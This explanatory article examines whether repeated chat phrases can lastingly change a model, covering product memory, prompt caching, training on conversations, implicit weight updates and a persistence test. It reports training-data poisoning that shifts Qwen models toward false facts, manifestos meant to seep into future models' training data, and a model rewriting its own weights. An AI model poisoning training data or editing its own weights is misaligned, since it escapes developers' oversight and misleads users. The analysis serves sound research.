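The most obvious candidate is ChatGPT's memory feature. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the feature developed. In April 2024, ChatGPT began to save notes, usually when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from the chat history without being asked, and in June 2026 it released a more capable version.

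Users of Spiral Personas credited the update of April 10, 2025, which let ChatGPT refer to past chats. That update may have helped to maintain the personas, but the sudden increase began at the start of April, so Lopez thinks a model update on March 27 is more likely to have caused it.

ChatGPT's memory doesn't depend on repetition. OpenAI describes good memory as a user saying something once and ChatGPT remembering it in later chats. Repeating a phrase in many conversations might make the background process more likely to record it, but this is a guess about how the process selects information.

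Users can also easily mistake ChatGPT's memory for a change in the model. ChatGPT uses stored information only when it seems relevant, so a phrase may return in some sessions and not in others. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The memory summary can leave out details, and the list of sources below a response may not show everything that influenced it. A user could therefore delete the original conversation, find no sign of the phrase in the summary, and still see it in a new chat.

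Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has similar features. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default in personal plans, and Claude saves individual topics during a chat and keeps them after the user deletes the conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. An experimental feature imports memories from other AI services, which is another way to move a persona between companies without changing either model.

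Files work in the same way. A user can save a description of a persona in a project, and a coding agent can read the same configuration file at the start of every session. Web search can also bring one user's text into another person's context, as when a chatbot retrieves a manifesto that a stranger posted online. The model responds to the manifesto as it would to any other text in the prompt, and the influence ends when the text is no longer there.

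### Why prompt caching isn't memory

Prompt caching keeps data from one request for use in another, but it does not change the model. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system message. The provider can store the keys and values for this text to avoid computing them again, but it can reuse them only for a request that begins with exactly the same tokens.

Suppose two sessions share a 2,000-token system message, and the first user then repeats a phrase a hundred times. The second session can reuse the stored rows for the system message, but those rows contain no information about the phrase, because the causal mask kept the earlier tokens from attending to it. The second session could reuse the rows for the phrase only if its own prompt had the phrase in the same place. Caching therefore saves computation without giving the model any information its current prompt lacks.

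### Later training on conversations

A conversation can also affect the weights if a developer trains a model on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers or from its API, which lets other programs use its models.

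According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user has allowed it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. A user can change the setting later, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, this doesn't remove the data from models already trained or from training already started.

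This route is slow and uncertain. It can't explain why a phrase returns the next day in the same model version, because the user would have to wait for a newly trained one. The conversation would also be a tiny part of the training data. Some people still try to use this route deliberately. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to bring these ideas into the training data of future models, and recommends that AI companies filter them out. Lopez did not test whether any manifesto had affected a model through training.

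### Repetition during training

Repetition can certainly change a model if it happens in training. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 entities. Each fact had a correct version and a plausible false one, such as Marseille instead of Paris for the capital of France. The statements appeared in many forms, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. For each question $x$, the researchers compared the probabilities of the correct answer $y^+$ and the false answer $y^-$:

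$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

A negative value means that the model prefers the false answer. They also checked the answers the models wrote:

| Share of false versions in the training data | Share of responses with the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

For example, when asked directly what hockey players hit, one model correctly answered "puck" before this training and "ball" afterwards. The share of ambiguous answers changed little, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for false shares of 50% and above, but the detailed results reach that level only at a false share of 90%.

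The change often came suddenly after a long period of stability. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Many current models can process that much text in a single conversation, but only training adjusts the weights at each step to make the text more probable.

These results are weak evidence about how much a single user could change a commercial model through its later training. Churina and colleagues trained only on statements about the chosen facts, so little other text competed with the false versions. Even then, a 10% share of false versions had a small effect. A phrase from one person's chats would make up a far smaller share of a developer's training data, although an invented phrase would have no correct version to compete with.

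### Models that change their weights in use

Some experimental architectures adjust part of their parameters while they read, a method called test-time training. The adjusted parameters act as a working memory for the current text, and they would outlast the session only if the operator saved them and loaded them again. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages describe memory features and later training, either of which could bring a phrase back, but they don't describe this kind of updating. The pages aren't complete technical descriptions, so they can't rule it out for every product.

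A model can also edit its own weights if someone gives it the means. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights and graded answers, and let it run itself. The model's edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on new problems, and its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. In one model family, only the largest model improved itself, while the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves.

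Liu's experiment shows that a model can make lasting changes to itself without conventional training. But this required access to the weights, a deliberate edit and a saved result, none of which is part of an ordinary chat.

### Implicit weight updates

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a certain change to its weights. This might seem to imply that reading the same text a hundred times must change the model lastingly.

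The result concerns the point where the output of an attention block enters a feed-forward block. In the simplest version, $A(x)$ is the attention output for the current token $x$ by itself, and $A(C, x)$ is the output when the context $C$ comes first. The feed-forward block starts by multiplying this output by a weight matrix $W$. The researchers looked for the smallest change $\Delta W$ that would produce the same result without the context:

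$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C, x)$$

The solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}.$$

They tested the equivalence on a ten-layer transformer trained for linear regression, and the two calculations differed by about $10^{-6}$. The implicit updates also resembled the changes from fine-tuning the model on the same examples. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to all positions in a text and to later layers, and again tested it on simple regression tasks.

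But the equation also shows why the effect doesn't last. Without the context, $A(C,x)$ equals $A(x)$, so $\Delta W$ is zero. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the computer never performs it. The computer calculates attention over the context in the usual way and multiplies the result by the original $W$, so the stored weights don't change during the session.

The update also depends on the current token. Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and that the context changes the attention output for one token from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$. For another token, it changes the output from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The required updates are

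$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first update has no effect on the second token's vector, so storing it would not reproduce the context's effect on that token. In this example, a single matrix, the sum of the two updates, works for both tokens. But a real model handles far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, and in general no fixed update reproduces the context's effect exactly for all of them.

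Researchers can build a lasting approximation of the context's effect. Dherin and colleagues calculated the separate updates for up to 100 sample tokens and fitted a single "thought patch" to them. In a one-layer model, the patch reproduced the effect of the context on new tokens more closely as the number of samples grew. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops this approach and describes the token-specific updates as "impractical for durable storage". Saving such a patch in the weights changes the model lastingly, but this is a separate editing step that doesn't happen when the model reads the prompt.

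### Testing for a lasting trace

An experimenter can check the claim directly with an open-weight model. They first record a checksum of the weights in memory and the probability the model assigns to an invented phrase after several neutral prompts. They then repeat the phrase a thousand times in a conversation, clear the context and take both measurements again. A different checksum would show that the weights had changed. If the checksum is the same but the probability has changed by more than rounding error, some of the old text or another stored state must still be influencing the model.

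Users can't inspect the weights of a commercial model, so a test has to rely on its responses. Each trial would have two parts:

1. In the first session, the experimenter repeats either a target phrase or a control phrase many times. Both are invented, equally long and harmless, and a random draw decides which one to use.
2. In a new session, the experimenter makes a neutral request, such as asking for a short story, without mentioning either phrase.

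A scorer who doesn't know which phrase came up in the first session then checks the response for the target. Every response needs its own first session, because responses that share one would not be independent tests of the claim.

The model version and settings must stay the same, and the second session must have no access to memories, files, custom instructions or search. This is usually easiest to ensure through the API, provided the experimenter's own software doesn't carry over text from the first session. An ordinary temporary chat in ChatGPT is no longer enough, because temporary chats can now use saved memories, as Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* in August. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the "Unpersonalized" option turns off memory, custom instructions and plugins, though limited information from earlier conversations may still be used in rare, high-risk situations.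 In Claude, the user can switch off memory for a chat before the first message, which also stops Claude from searching past chats.

If the target appears in 1% of responses after the control phrase, the experiment needs about 280 sessions per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5% at the 5% significance level. The target would then appear about 3 times in the control arm and 14 times in the other. Detecting a rise to 2% would take about 2,300 sessions per arm. If the target never appeared in 280 sessions, its true rate would probably be below about 1.1%, so the experiment could not rule out a very small effect.

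Comparing the two arms could miss a change to weights that all users share, because the target might then become more common after the control phrase too. The experimenter should therefore also run 280 neutral sessions before anyone has typed either phrase. Tests from other accounts, with memory switched on and with later model versions, could help to identify the cause of a positive result:

| Where the phrase becomes more common | Most likely explanation |
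|---|---|
| One account, only with memory on | Product memory |
| Any account, only when search is available | Retrieved text |
| Any account, only in a later model version | Training on text that contains the phrase |
| One account, same version, with all known sources off | Hidden context or weights stored for that account |
| Any account, same version, with all known sources off | A change to the shared weights or hidden instructions |

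The same design could test whether a persona persists. The scorer should look for details that one user invented, such as an unusual name, since spirals and talk of recursion appear in many people's conversations.
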